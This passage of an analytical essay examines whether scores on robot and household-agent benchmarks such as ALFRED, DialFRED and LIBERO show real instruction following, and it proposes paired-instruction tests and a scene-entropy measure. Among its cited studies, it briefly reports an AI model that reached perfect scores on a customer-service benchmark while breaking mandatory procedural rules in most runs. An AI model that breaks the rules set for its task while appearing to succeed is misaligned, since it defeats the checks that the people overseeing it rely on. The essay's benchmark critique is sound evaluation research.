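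Here $z_t$ is a list of numbers representing the model's state at time $t$, and $w_n$ is a list representing instruction $n$. The angle brackets measure how well two lists match, $\text{pos}(t)$ is the instruction the expert is following at time $t$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is small if the state matches the current instruction much better than it matches the others, which include instructions from other tasks. The model therefore has to carry information about the current instruction in the same numbers it uses to predict its next action.

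The second part gives the model a vocabulary closer to the annotators'. People write "take a half step left", but the simulator has no such action, so the agent has to turn left, move ahead and turn right. Yang and colleagues defined ten such "meta-actions" and wrote a program that finds the shortest way to describe each demonstration with them. This reduces about 50 actions to about ten. The model learns to predict the meta-action first, then uses it to predict the actual moves.

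| Version | Seen validation | Unseen validation |
|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 34.7% | 3.5% |
| With the matching loss only | 35.4% | 5.0% |
| With meta-actions only | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| With both (LACMA) | 36.9% | 8.2% |

Meta-actions made performance worse when used without the matching loss. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model then predicts meta-actions from visual input, and that errors in these predictions carry over into its actions.

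LACMA seems to follow the instructions more closely than E.T. Yang and colleagues altered the instructions and measured how well each model's output responded to the changes. In unseen rooms, LACMA scored 79.1 and E.T. scored 47.7. LACMA's routes there were also closer to the expert's. It scored 45.3, compared with 41.3 for E.T., on a measure that combines how much of the expert's path the agent covers with how well the path's length matches.

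When Yang and colleagues removed the steps at test time, LACMA completed no tasks, whereas E.T. still completed 22.0% in seen rooms. They interpret this as evidence that LACMA is more sensitive to language. The result shows that LACMA depends on having the steps, but not that it understands them, because a model can fail simply because part of its usual input is missing. The return steps of ALFRED-L would be a better test, since they leave the usual instructions in place and add one that the model has to act on.

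LACMA followed the steps more closely but still completed only 9.2% of the test tasks in unseen rooms. That was about twice as many as E.T. completed when trained on the same data, but fewer than the 11.12% that HiTUT had completed two years earlier when given only the goal.

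## What the shortcut does and does not show about grounded instruction following

As the comparison of LACMA with HiTUT suggests, a high ALFRED score is a poor guide to how closely an agent attends to its instructions. Whether that matters depends on which of these claims someone wants the score to support:

- Goal achievement: the agent brings about what the goal sentence asks for.
- Grounding: the agent connects words to the right objects in the room.
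- Procedure following: the agent does the task in the way the step-by-step instructions describe.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. The paper reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and finds that 61.2% targeted something with several parts, in which case it recommends measuring each part separately. ALFRED's success rate is a single number, which can be enough for some purposes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, accepts that an overall score can rank models even if it can't support claims about one component.

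### Goals and objects

Success in ALFRED is good evidence that an agent can achieve goals of the seven types. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a benchmark of this kind. A passing result should mean that the agent completed the task, and only an agent with the ability in question should be able to complete it. The paper's example of a failure is τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, because some requests were impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and doing nothing counted as the right response. No strategy this simple works in ALFRED. When Shridhar and colleagues had an agent choose actions and masks at random, it completed no tasks, even with no limit on failed actions.

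The check has flaws where an annotator's goal doesn't match the settings that generated the task. An agent told to "Clean a red cloth" fails if it washes the cloth and leaves it in the sink. An agent told to use the top shelf of a rack probably passes if it uses the bottom one. These mismatches make the score noisier, but they don't let an agent succeed without doing any of the task.

Success on these tasks is considerable evidence that an agent has grounded nouns, but very little evidence that it has grounded words that distinguish one object from another of the same kind. Suglia, Konstas and Lemon (2023), in *Visually Grounded Language Learning*, argue that the connection between a word and a thing becomes concrete once the agent perceives the thing. FILM meets this standard for nouns, since it can find a cloth in a room it has never seen when given the word "rag". Min and colleagues report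 that it found the first object it needed in 80.51% of episodes in the unseen validation rooms but completed only about 20% of the tasks. The success rate may therefore understate this ability.

Given a phrase such as "the pan on the left", an agent could fail to connect "left" with anything in the scene and lose no points, because any object of the right class counts.

### The argument about procedures

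The argument that ALFRED success is no evidence of procedure following has three premises:

1. An agent follows a procedure only if it would have acted differently when given a different one.
2. ALFRED never gives an agent two procedures for the same goal in the same room.
3. ALFRED checks only the state of the room at the end.

If these are all true, success can't show that an agent followed its procedure.

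The first premise rests on the difference between following an instruction and merely doing what it describes. Someone who always washes mugs in the kitchen sink hasn't followed an instruction to use that sink just by washing another mug there. The premise holds only if the alternative instruction asks for something the agent is able and willing to do, since a cook may faithfully follow a recipe and still refuse a version that calls for spoiled milk. The agent's behaviour also has to change as the new instruction asks, because a garbled sentence can make an agent turn the wrong way too. In *NavBind*, a study of models that follow route instructions, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that a model followed the changed instruction.

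The second premise holds for ALFRED if "the same room" means a room with everything in the same place. ALFRED's three demonstrations of a task in one room do follow three different procedures, but their starting positions also differ. An agent that looks around will therefore take a different route each time, whether or not it reads the steps. The annotators' different descriptions of one demonstration don't count as different procedures, because they all describe the same run.

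The third premise is true of the success rate, although the final state contains traces of earlier actions. For example, an egg is hot at the end only if the agent heated it. But the goal already specifies a hot egg, so the egg's temperature doesn't show whether the agent read the steps or only the goal.

Comparing routes would check more than the end state, and entrants to the ALFRED leaderboard already submit their actions, but the comparison would be a weak test of instruction following. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of this kind for Room-to-Room, a dataset in which agents follow written routes through photographed homes. They also found the dataset poorly suited to testing instruction following because its routes are the shortest ones to the goal, so an agent that simply knows where to go will match the description. To avoid this, they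 joined short routes into longer, less direct ones. ALFRED would have the same problem because its planner also takes the shortest path from one object to the next.

When a procedure is mandatory, checking only the end state can miss many violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, got a perfect score on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that checks the final state of a database and the agent's final message. In 48 of the runs (83%), the model broke at least one procedural rule. At least one of these rules, which forbids sending text and calling a tool in the same message, matters little to the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for reaching the correct final state while violating mandatory constraints. The term would be unfair to ALFRED agents, because ALFRED's steps were never mandatory.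 Shridhar and colleagues note that an agent can complete a task without imitating the expert exactly.

The conclusion that success "can't show" procedure following is slightly too strong. If agents succeed more often with the steps than without them, each success is some evidence that the agent used the steps. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an agent is equally likely to have used them or not. After one success, the probability that it used them is

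$$\frac{S_{\text{steps}}}{S_{\text{steps}} + S_{\text{goal}}}$$

where $S_{\text{steps}}$ and $S_{\text{goal}}$ are the success rates with the steps and with only the goal. ESCAPE's scores in unseen test rooms give 60.79 / (60.79 + 56.04), or about 0.52. One success therefore raises the probability from 50% to 52%, and "used" here includes treating the steps as extra text for a classifier. The scores that Shridhar and colleagues reported for their baseline in seen validation rooms, 2.4% and 0.1%, give 0.96. In 2020 it was reasonable to infer from a success that the agent had used the steps, because the agents that researchers had tested failed without them.

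### Taking away one kind of input

Researchers already looked for shortcuts by removing one kind of input and seeing how much of the score remained. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, who all later worked on ALFRED, did this in *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) for several tasks in which an agent moves around a building or answers questions about it. They retrained published models without images or without language, and compared them with simple baselines such as walking in a random direction or always giving the most common answer. The table shows results in buildings that were new to the models.

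| Task | Full model | No images | No language | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room: follow a written route | 19.6% | 22.1% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
| THOR-Nav: go to a fridge, bin or microwave | 18.1% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| EQA: answer questions about a home | 64.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| IQUAD: answer questions about a room | 88.3% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 41.7% |

On Room-to-Room, the model without images beat the full model when both were trained only along the correct routes, as the models in the table were. When Thomason and colleagues also let the models learn from their own moves, the full model reached 21.8%, compared with 13.9% without images and 13.3% without language.

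The contrast between EQA and IQUAD shows how much a dataset's construction matters. A model can answer nearly half of the EQA questions without seeing the home, partly because some answers are common. For example, half of the bathtubs in the questions are grey. IQUAD uses randomly arranged rooms so that the question alone won't give away the answer. Without either input, the model did little or no better on IQUAD than the simple baseline.

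ALFRED does well by this standard. Shridhar and colleagues' baseline completed almost no tasks without language or without images, and HLSM, a much stronger agent, completed less than 1% of tasks without the goal. Some newer robot benchmarks do much worse. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained without instructions averaged 44.6% on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. It attributes this to test scenes that closely resemble the training scenes.

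But removing all the language can't reveal ALFRED's main shortcut, because it removes the goal along with the steps. Shridhar and colleagues also tried removing only the steps, which is the test needed, and their model failed. This made the steps look necessary, but a weak model may fail without an input simply because it is weak. Success without an input is much better evidence, since it proves that the benchmark doesn't require that input. HLSM and FILM succeeded without the steps in 2021.

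### The case for working from the goal alone

Blukis and colleagues see ignoring the steps as a strength. They argue that people at home are more likely to state a goal than to dictate every action, and that a robot that needs only the goal is easier to talk to. Such a robot also has more to work out. Given "secure two discs in a bedroom safe", it must infer that "secure" applies to each disc separately and that it may have to open the safe first. Min and colleagues add that agents that rely on the steps do best in rooms they trained in, but a robot maker would more realistically train its robots centrally and then send them into unfamiliar homes.

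These are good reasons to value a high score from the goal alone, but only as a measure of goal achievement. How much reasoning the score reflects also depends on the agent. HLSM has to work out the order of its sub-goals, whereas Min and colleagues largely settled that order for FILM when they wrote its seven templates. When people do specify a method, they often have a reason the robot can't guess, such as a mug with a metal rim that mustn't go in the microwave. Such requests may be rare, but ignoring one could cause serious damage.

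FILM has to understand some language to choose the task type and objects. Its classifiers must learn, for example, that "rinsed" and "washed" call for the same actions. But this understanding is narrow, because FILM loses any distinction that doesn't change one of the classifiers' few outputs, so "wash the mug twice" produces the same plan as "wash the mug".

Success in unseen rooms is good evidence of grounding, because the agent has to find everything in an unfamiliar room. But this doesn't show whether it is following the steps or its own template, since the agent has to find a sink either way.

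The hardest objection to answer is that competent people skip instructions too. Someone who knows how to wash a mug doesn't read six sentences about it, and the participants who completed 91% of ALFRED's tasks may have skipped many of the written steps. Ignoring redundant instructions isn't a defect in a person, so it seems unfair to count it as one in an agent.

Criticizing FILM only for skipping steps it didn't need would be unfair. The difference between a person and FILM appears when the instructions contain something unexpected. A person who reads that the kitchen drain is blocked will wash the mug in the bathroom, while FILM has no way to represent that request. ALFRED has no episodes like this, so it can't distinguish the two. The objection therefore supports the argument about procedures, because if people can skip the steps and still succeed, their 91% success rate doesn't measure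 procedure following either.

### One goal and two sinks

One could test whether an agent follows a procedure by giving it the same goal twice, in the same room with everything in the same place, but with different steps. For example, the goal could be to put a clean mug in the coffee machine, in a kitchen with one sink under the window and another by the door. The two lists of steps would be identical except for which sink the agent should use to wash the mug.

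FILM's classifiers would return the same task type (Clean and Place), object (mug) and destination (coffee machine) for both lists of steps. The template specifies only "sink", so the agent would go to the closest sink it had mapped. If its search went the same way both times, it would use the same sink, whereas an agent that followed the steps would use a different sink for each list. Both agents would have the same ALFRED success rate, because the mug ends up clean and in the coffee machine either way.

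A score for using the requested sink would be better, but it should count pairs of episodes. Suppose an agent ignores the steps and uses the window sink with probability $p$. Its average over the two episodes is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p + (1-p)\big] = 50\%$$

whatever its habits. The probability that it gets both episodes right is $p(1-p)$, assuming its choices are independent, and this is never more than 25%. For agents that otherwise make no mistakes, the scores would be:

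| Agent | ALFRED success | Requested sink used | Both episodes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same sink | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses a sink at random | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A second pair could use the goal "Put a heated apple on the counter". One list would have the agent use the microwave, and the other would forbid the microwave and have the agent warm the apple in a pan on the stove. This assumes the simulator lets the agent heat an apple on the stove. FILM's template for Heat and Place always uses the microwave, so with the second list FILM would break the rule and still get full marks on ALFRED. The word "pan" might also mislead a classifier into choosing Stack and Place, and the agent would then put the apple in a pan and carry it to the counter cold. The instructions would have changed the agent's behaviour without the agent having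 followed them.

Telling the agent which sink to use is a cleaner test than telling it to use a stove instead of the microwave. An agent trained on ALFRED has never heated anything on a stove, so it might fail even if it understood the instruction. Using the other sink takes no new skill. It also doesn't require the agent to continue after its usual last action, a requirement that makes the return steps in ALFRED-L hard to interpret. Pairs of instructions that differ only in wording, and so call for the same sink, would still be a sensible addition.

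Both options must also be plausible given what the agent sees. In *CAST* (2025), a standard robot model often wavered between actions when extra objects in the scene made several plausible. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also gives robots more than one feasible task in the same scene.

### When success and following come apart

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on route instructions. They took pairs of routes that share a stretch and then fork, and recombined the written instructions so that the same first part could lead into either branch. This produced 3,252 situations in which a model has the same position, view and history but may receive either of two instructions. They then looked at the model's next four actions.

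The models assign a probability to each action, so Sun and colleagues could measure preferences as well as choices. Let $L_{s,g}$ be the average negative log-probability of the actions for branch $g$ when the instruction describes branch $s$. The average advantage of the matching instruction is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{B,A} - L_{A,A}) + (L_{A,B} - L_{B,B})\big]$$

If the instruction has no effect on a model's predictions, $d$ is 0. The ratio is $e^d$, and a ratio of 2 means that the correct actions are, on average, twice as likely under the matching instruction as under the other one.

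| Model | Success on ordinary routes | Same actions under both instructions | Both branches likelier under their own instruction | Ratio $e^d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 29.2% | 1.01 |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 1.55 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 80.4% | 2.31 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 72.9% | 1.44 |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate but hardly responds to the instruction. Its 29.2% is close to the 25% that Sun and colleagues expect by chance. FutureNav and StreamVLN succeed about equally often, but StreamVLN's preferences shift much further towards the instructed branch. FutureNav still changes its actions more often, which again shows that counting changes isn't enough.

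*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (tests of the same ability agree) and discriminant validity (tests of different abilities don't agree too closely). By that reasoning, Sun and colleagues' results suggest that navigation success and instruction following are different abilities. Four models are too few to show how the two are usually related, and the success rates come from ordinary routes rather than the forks. Uni-NaVid may also be more responsive than it looks, because four actions may be too short a window for a model that moves forward a little before it turns.

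StreamVLN responded less to its instructions when it had already completed more of them. It chose the same actions for both branches in 30.8% of cases when the completed part was at most 47 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and in 35.6% when it was at least 77 tokens long. ALFRED's steps run to about 80 words, so a test with two sinks should put the washing early in some tasks and late in others.

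## DialFRED: more task types and less specific instructions

DialFRED, the extension of ALFRED that Gao and colleagues released in 2022, was partly a response to agents like FILM. It keeps ALFRED's rooms, objects and actions, but the tasks are shorter, the instructions are vaguer, and the agent can ask questions.

Gao and colleagues observe that ALFRED tasks of the same type need nearly the same sub-goals, and that sub-goals of the same kind need nearly the same actions. They write that this "limited variety in tasks and sub-goals precludes instructions understanding", because a model can classify the task type from the goal and do well without the step-by-step instructions.

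DialFRED cites two papers for this. Min and colleagues' paper on FILM fits exactly, but Blukis and colleagues' paper on HLSM fits only in part, because HLSM doesn't use the step-by-step instructions but has no task-type classifier either. The difference matters because adding task types makes more work for a classifier but does little to stop an agent that builds its plan as it goes.

### From eight kinds of sub-goal to 25

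A DialFRED episode is only one part of an ALFRED chore, such as going to the microwave and heating the potato. It consists of a starting room state, a target state and one instruction.

Gao and colleagues made these stretches from ALFRED's sub-goals in two ways:

- Splitting: cleaning an object becomes three tasks, which are putting it in the sink, turning the tap on and turning the tap off.
- Merging: going to the fridge and opening the fridge become one task.

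DialFRED also keeps the original sub-goals, so washing a pot from start to finish is still a separate task. The table groups the 25 task types.

| What the agent does | Types | An instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One thing | Move, Pick, Put, Open, Close, Slice, Turn on, Turn off | "Open the safe." |
| A fixed routine | Clean, Cool, Heat | "Chill the tomato." |
| Walks somewhere, then does one of the above | Move & Clean, Close, Cool, Heat, Open, Pick, Put, Slice or Turn on | "Grab the fork." |
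| Opens something, takes an object out or puts it in, closes it | Open & Pick & Close, Open & Put & Close | "Put into the fridge." |
| Picks something up and carries it | Pick & Move, Pick & Move & Put, Pick & Move & Slice | "Cut the bread with a knife." |

Of the 17 task types that DialFRED adds to ALFRED's eight, only three (opening, closing and turning off) come from splitting. The other 14 are merged types, which are sequences of the remaining 11. The agent's 12 physical actions are the same as in ALFRED.

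The dataset has 34,253 training tasks, 1,296 validation tasks in seen rooms and 1,363 in unseen rooms. Gao and colleagues split the validation tasks by room and held back no task type, so the unseen part tests new rooms but not new task types. The unseen rooms are probably just the four in ALFRED's validation set, because the questions that Gao and colleagues collected cover 112 rooms, the sum of ALFRED's 108 training rooms and those four.

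### Instructions that leave out the walk

Gao and colleagues wrote a template for each basic action and generated the instructions from the templates. The instruction for a merged task combines several templates in order, as in "Go to the sinkbasin, wash the ladle." They also generated instructions that name only the main action, so an agent told to "open the microwave" may have to cross the kitchen first.

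Instructions for picking things up are the most ambiguous. Three of the printed examples look alike but call for different actions:

- "Take the egg." The agent picks up the egg.
- "Grab the fork." The agent walks to the counter and picks up the fork.
- "Pick up the cup." The agent opens the microwave, picks up the cup and closes the microwave.

A classifier that reads only the text can't reliably tell these types apart. Gao and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the agent to have to use its position and surroundings as well as the words. They also argue that people talk this way, which seems right.

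But an agent like FILM may not have to tell them apart. Its controller already walks to any object that is out of reach, so "Open" and "Move & Open" would be the same entry in its plan. That removes the nine types that only add a walk at the start, leaving 16. The missing words are a bigger problem for an end-to-end model, which has to choose at every step between walking and handling an object.

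DialFRED's instructions are easier to interpret than ALFRED's in one respect. Nouns in the printed examples, such as "sinkbasin", "tissuebox" and "floorlamp", are the simulator's own object names. ALFRED's annotators chose their own words, which classifiers often misread. A list of verbs and object names would probably be enough to interpret most DialFRED instructions correctly.

### Asking for help

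The agent can ask three types of question:

- Location: "Where is the fork?"
- Appearance: "What does the knife look like?"
- Direction: "Which direction should I turn to?"

To find out what people would ask, Gao and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk an instruction and a ten-second clip of the room just before the task. Each worker chose a question from a list built from the nouns in the instruction, or typed a new one. The worker then watched the expert do the task, answered the question, and marked whether it had been necessary. Two workers did this for each of 29,376 tasks. Gao and colleagues discarded answers completed in under 15 seconds, which left about 53,000 question-answer pairs.

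The workers seldom agreed on what to ask. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gao and colleagues don't report how many workers thought their question had been necessary, which would have indicated how often people found the instruction sufficient.

When an agent asks a question, a program called the oracle answers it using the simulator's record of the room. For questions about location, the oracle gives the object's direction from the agent and what the object is on or in ("The fork is behind you on the countertop"). For appearance, it gives the object's colour and material. For direction, it compares the agent's starting position with where the expert's demonstration ended, so the answer reveals part of the solution.

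### The questioner and the performer

Gao and colleagues' baseline consists of two networks. The performer, which acts in the room, is the E.T. model that Pashevich and colleagues developed for ALFRED. It learned to imitate the expert from instructions combined with different sets of questions and answers. The answers came from the oracle's templates, so the performer never trained on the workers' wording.

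The questioner is a smaller recurrent network that reads the instruction and the current image. It produces a question type and an object, such as "location, fork", or chooses not to ask. It first learned to copy the workers' choices. Gao and colleagues then improved it by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

- 1 for completing the task
- −0.01 for each step
- −0.05 for each question
- −0.1 for each question that the oracle can't answer, such as one about an object that has nothing to do with the task

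Under these rewards, a question offsets its penalty if the answer raises the chance of success by five percentage points or saves five steps. The performer didn't change during this stage.

The reinforcement learning used the validation tasks in seen rooms, so these versions' scores in seen rooms come from data they had trained on. Only the scores in unseen rooms give a fair comparison.

### How much the answers help

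One of the simpler questioners in the comparison asks a random question whenever the performer seems unsure, meaning that

$$\min_t \left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right) < 0.5$$

where $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the performer's two most likely actions at step $t$. If it gives 60% to moving ahead and 30% to turning left, the difference is 0.3 and it gets an answer.

| What the performer receives | Questions per task | Success, seen | Success, unseen | Path-weighted, unseen |
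|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0 | 25.4% | 18.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers to all valid questions | 3.24 | 43.4% | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Answers to a random type of question, or none | 0.81 | 39.9% | 27.9% | 17.3% |
| A random answer when unsure | 0.52 | 46.6% | 29.5% | 18.7% |
| Trained questioner, at the start only | 0.37 | 47.3% | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| Trained questioner, every five steps | 0.71 | 47.8% | 33.6% | 20.4% |

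Most of the gain comes from having answers at all. In unseen rooms, the best trained questioner beats the version given every answer by only 1.6 points, or 22 tasks out of 1,363, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone. But when it asks only at the start, the trained questioner matches the version given every answer while asking about a ninth as many questions. It also clearly beats asking random questions, so choosing questions well helps when few are asked.

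These results are better evidence that E.T. uses language than most of its results on ALFRED. When Akula and colleagues retrained it without ALFRED's step-by-step instructions, it succeeded about 1% less often in seen rooms. On DialFRED, the version trained without answers succeeds over 40% less often than the version with all of them, in both seen and unseen rooms. One likely reason is that the oracle's answers are far easier to act on than 60 words of walking directions. They are short, use a few fixed phrases and describe where things are from the agent's present position, as in "The fork is behind you."

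Gao and colleagues also made the oracle ignore half the questions of one type. The table shows the success rate in unseen rooms for the trained questioner that asks every five steps and for random questions.

| Type left half unanswered | Trained questioner | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 28.4% |
| Location | 32.2% | 26.0% |
| Appearance | 32.4% | 26.1% |
| Direction | 33.0% | 26.2% |

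They conclude that location answers are probably the most useful. The figures hardly support that, because the trained questioner's scores without half of the location answers and without half of the appearance answers differ by about three tasks. (The random questioner's ordinary score is itself 28.4% here and 27.9% in the main comparison.)

The trained questioner did change what it asked. When location answers became unreliable, location questions fell from 65% to 47% of the total and direction questions rose from 21% to 38%. When appearance answers became unreliable, it asked almost only about location.

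Asking more often helps slightly. When the penalties for questions were cut sharply, a questioner that could ask after every action reached 34.7% in unseen rooms, 1.1 points more than the one that could ask every five steps. It asked 21 questions per task, about thirty times as many, and answering them would probably be more work for a person than doing a simple task such as fetching a fork.

### Did DialFRED remove the shortcut?

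Gao and colleagues wanted to "ensure the necessity of instruction following", but they didn't directly test whether it was necessary. All six of their baselines receive the instruction, and none of them classifies the task type. The comparison shows what happens without the answers, but not how well an agent would do with no instruction, or with 25 templates and a map.

An agent with no instruction might do better on DialFRED than expected. Shridhar and colleagues' baseline was good at heating objects even without language, and DialFRED tests almost only single sub-goals and short combinations of them. Its tasks are also stretches of ALFRED demonstrations, so the starting position may reveal much of the task. An agent that starts at a sink holding a dirty mug needs little language to guess what comes next. This is only a suspicion, and it applies much less to tasks that begin with navigation.

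Templates would also be easy to write, since Gao and colleagues give an example sequence of actions for each of the 25 types. DialFRED does improve on ALFRED, because the agent would sometimes have to look at the room before choosing a template, for instance to see whether the cup is inside a closed microwave.

Agents can't skip the step-by-step instructions in DialFRED, because each task has only one instruction. This removes the redundancy in ALFRED, but it doesn't test how agents use a procedure. ALFRED agents already needed the goal sentence. DialFRED shortens that goal to something like "wash the pot", and success still depends on whether the room reaches the target state.

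The evaluation also no longer covers long plans. In 19 of the 25 types, the agent has at most three things to do, counting a whole walk as one. An agent could do very well on these and still fail at chores. If it completed 90% of sub-goals and its failures were independent, it would finish an ALFRED task of average length with a probability of

$$0.9^{7.5} \approx 0.45$$

or 45%. Starting each stretch from the expert's position also hides some errors, as it did in Akula and colleagues' sub-goal tests.

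DialFRED's scoring is a clearer advance. Sarch, Somani and colleagues (2024) point out in *HELPER-X* that a DialFRED agent has to use one specific object, whereas in ALFRED any object of the right class will do. Suppose two knives lie on a table and the oracle has said the right one is yellow. An agent that ignores the word "yellow" will often take the wrong knife and fail. DialFRED can therefore test whether an agent uses words that distinguish objects of the same kind, which ALFRED can't do. Gao and colleagues don't report how many tasks have more than one candidate, so it is hard to tell how much of the score depends on this.

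### Later agents on DialFRED

*DialMAT* (Kaneda, Korekata and colleagues, 2023), from Keio University, won a DialFRED competition at a computer-vision workshop that year. It builds on E.T., keeps the design of Gao and colleagues' questioner, and adds stronger pretrained models for reading text and images. During training, the team also made small changes to the performer's internal representations, chosen to make the task harder, so that it would learn to cope with them.

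Kaneda and colleagues couldn't score every version on the hidden test set, so they split the 1,363 unseen validation tasks in two and tested on 678 of them.

| Version | Success | Path-weighted success |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' baseline | 31% | 19% |
| DialMAT without the disturbances | 34% | 20% |
| DialMAT with disturbances to actions only | 36% | 21% |
| DialMAT | 39% | 23% |

DialMAT completed only 14% of the 1,092 tasks in the hidden test set. The drop from 39% is too large to be chance, and Kaneda and colleagues don't explain it. The hidden tasks may be harder, which can't be ruled out without a test score for the baseline. But if the unseen validation tasks really come from only four rooms, progress on them may be poor evidence of progress in other rooms.

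The most recent DialFRED scores seem to be from Sarch and colleagues in April 2024. Their agent, HELPER-X, uses GPT-4 to write a short program for each task, drawing on the three most similar examples from a small memory. The agent builds a three-dimensional map and searches for objects that aren't on it. It asks a question when it hasn't located an object or has seen several of the same kind. One version of HELPER-X picks a prompt written for the benchmark at hand, and the other uses the same prompt for every benchmark.

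The table compares it with E.T. in unseen validation rooms. E.T.'s ALFRED figure is for the version that also trained on synthetic demonstrations.

| Agent | Whole ALFRED tasks | DialFRED, no questions | DialFRED, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 7.3% | 18.3% | 33.6% |
| HELPER-X, separate prompts | 35.4% | 16.48% | 18.96% |
| HELPER-X, one prompt | 34.0% | not reported | 19.99% |

Oddly, HELPER-X completes over a third of ALFRED's long tasks but only a fifth of DialFRED's short ones, while E.T. does better on the short ones. The need to find one specific object must explain some of this. Sarch and colleagues also point to training, since E.T. learned from thousands of demonstrations and HELPER-X had seven DialFRED examples in its memory.

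Another possible reason is that DialFRED has conventions that aren't in its instructions. For "Take the mug to the sidetable", the expert picks up the mug and goes to the table but doesn't put the mug down. For "Pick up the cup", the expert closes the microwave afterwards. A model trained on 34,253 tasks will have learned these conventions. GPT-4 would sensibly put the mug on the table, which counts as a failure if the target state has the mug still in the agent's hand. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Sarch and colleagues report how often this happens. If it is common, DialFRED has a new regularity that rewards familiarity with the dataset over a reasonable reading of the instruction.

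Questions also help HELPER-X much less than they help E.T., adding 2.48 points compared with about 15. Sarch and colleagues present the smaller gain as a sign that HELPER-X asks efficiently. It may equally be that an agent with a map can find most things by looking and so has little need for the answers, as with the step-by-step instructions in ALFRED.

A newer test is harder to complete without answers to the agent's questions. *ZeroHero* (2026), which is about training small language agents, uses a version of the text-only ALFWorld in which the request names the kind of object but omits either the destination, or both the treatment (such as heating) and the number of objects, or all three. The agent can ask up to eight questions in its own words, and a small language model answers them from a list of facts about the task that the agent can't see.

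In DialFRED, the answers mostly help the agent find and recognise things, but here the agent needs them to learn its goal. An agent that never asks can only guess where the apple should go. The six task types and their end conditions still come from ALFWorld, though, so an agent that has asked where the object goes, how to treat it and how many are needed could then use one of six fixed plans.

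## Benchmarks built so that the instruction has to be used

An agent needs an instruction only if the same scene allows at least two tasks or procedures and the agent has no other way to tell which one to carry out. In ALFRED, the agent needs the goal sentence but not the step-by-step instructions. In many benchmarks for robot arms, the agent could do without the goal sentence too, because it can infer the task from the scene.

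LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark from 2023, has this second problem. A robot arm carries out tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The 40 test tasks form four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. Most systems tested on LIBERO are vision-language-action models, end-to-end models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Many complete over 90% of the tasks.

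### Scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, introduce a measure of how far the scene leaves the task open. Scene entropy is the uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who sees the starting scene but not the instruction:

$$H(T \mid S) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, h_s \quad \text{with} \quad h_s = \sum_{t} p(t \mid s)\, \log_2 \frac{1}{p(t \mid s)}$$

Here $h_s$ is the uncertainty about the task within scene $s$, $p(s)$ is the share of training demonstrations that start from that scene, and $p(t \mid s)$ is the share of those that show task $t$. A scene consists of the objects, the range of places where they can start, and any visible states. Different wordings of one task count as a single task. The entropy is 0 bits if every scene has only one task, and 4 bits if every scene has 16 equally common tasks.

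Guo and colleagues built their own benchmark, RoboFollow, to have high scene entropy. Its 75 training tasks fall into six groups that each share a starting scene. Four groups have 16 tasks, one has 7 and one has 4. A choice among 16 equally common tasks is worth 4 bits, a choice among 7 about 2.807 bits, and a choice among 4 exactly 2 bits. Every task has 50 demonstrations, so each group counts in proportion to its number of tasks:

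$$H \approx \frac{(4 \times 16) \times 4 + 7 \times 2.807 + 4 \times 2}{75} = \frac{283.65}{75} \approx 3.782 \text{ bits}$$

This is about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO averages 0.880 bits, but its suites differ greatly. The last column of this table shows the most a robot could complete if it always did the same thing in a given scene, assuming that no single behaviour completes two tasks. It is a rough calculation from the number of tasks per scene, not a published figure.

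| Tasks | Scene entropy | Ceiling without reading |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 0 bits | 100% |
| LIBERO Object | 0 bits | 100% |
| LIBERO Goal | 3.322 bits | 10% |
| LIBERO Long | 0.200 bits | 90% |
| RoboFollow | 3.782 bits | 8% |

Only LIBERO's Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, requires a robot to use the instruction. A robot that ignored every instruction could therefore, in principle, average 75% on LIBERO.

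Many chores are possible in an ALFRED kitchen, so measuring scene entropy wouldn't detect the benchmark's shortcut. The measure that matters for the step-by-step instructions is $H(P \mid S, G)$, the uncertainty about the procedure $P$ once the agent knows the scene $S$ and the goal $G$. This is zero in ALFRED. It would be 1 bit if the same scene and goal had two equally common lists of steps that differed only in which sink to use.

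### Changing LIBERO's instructions

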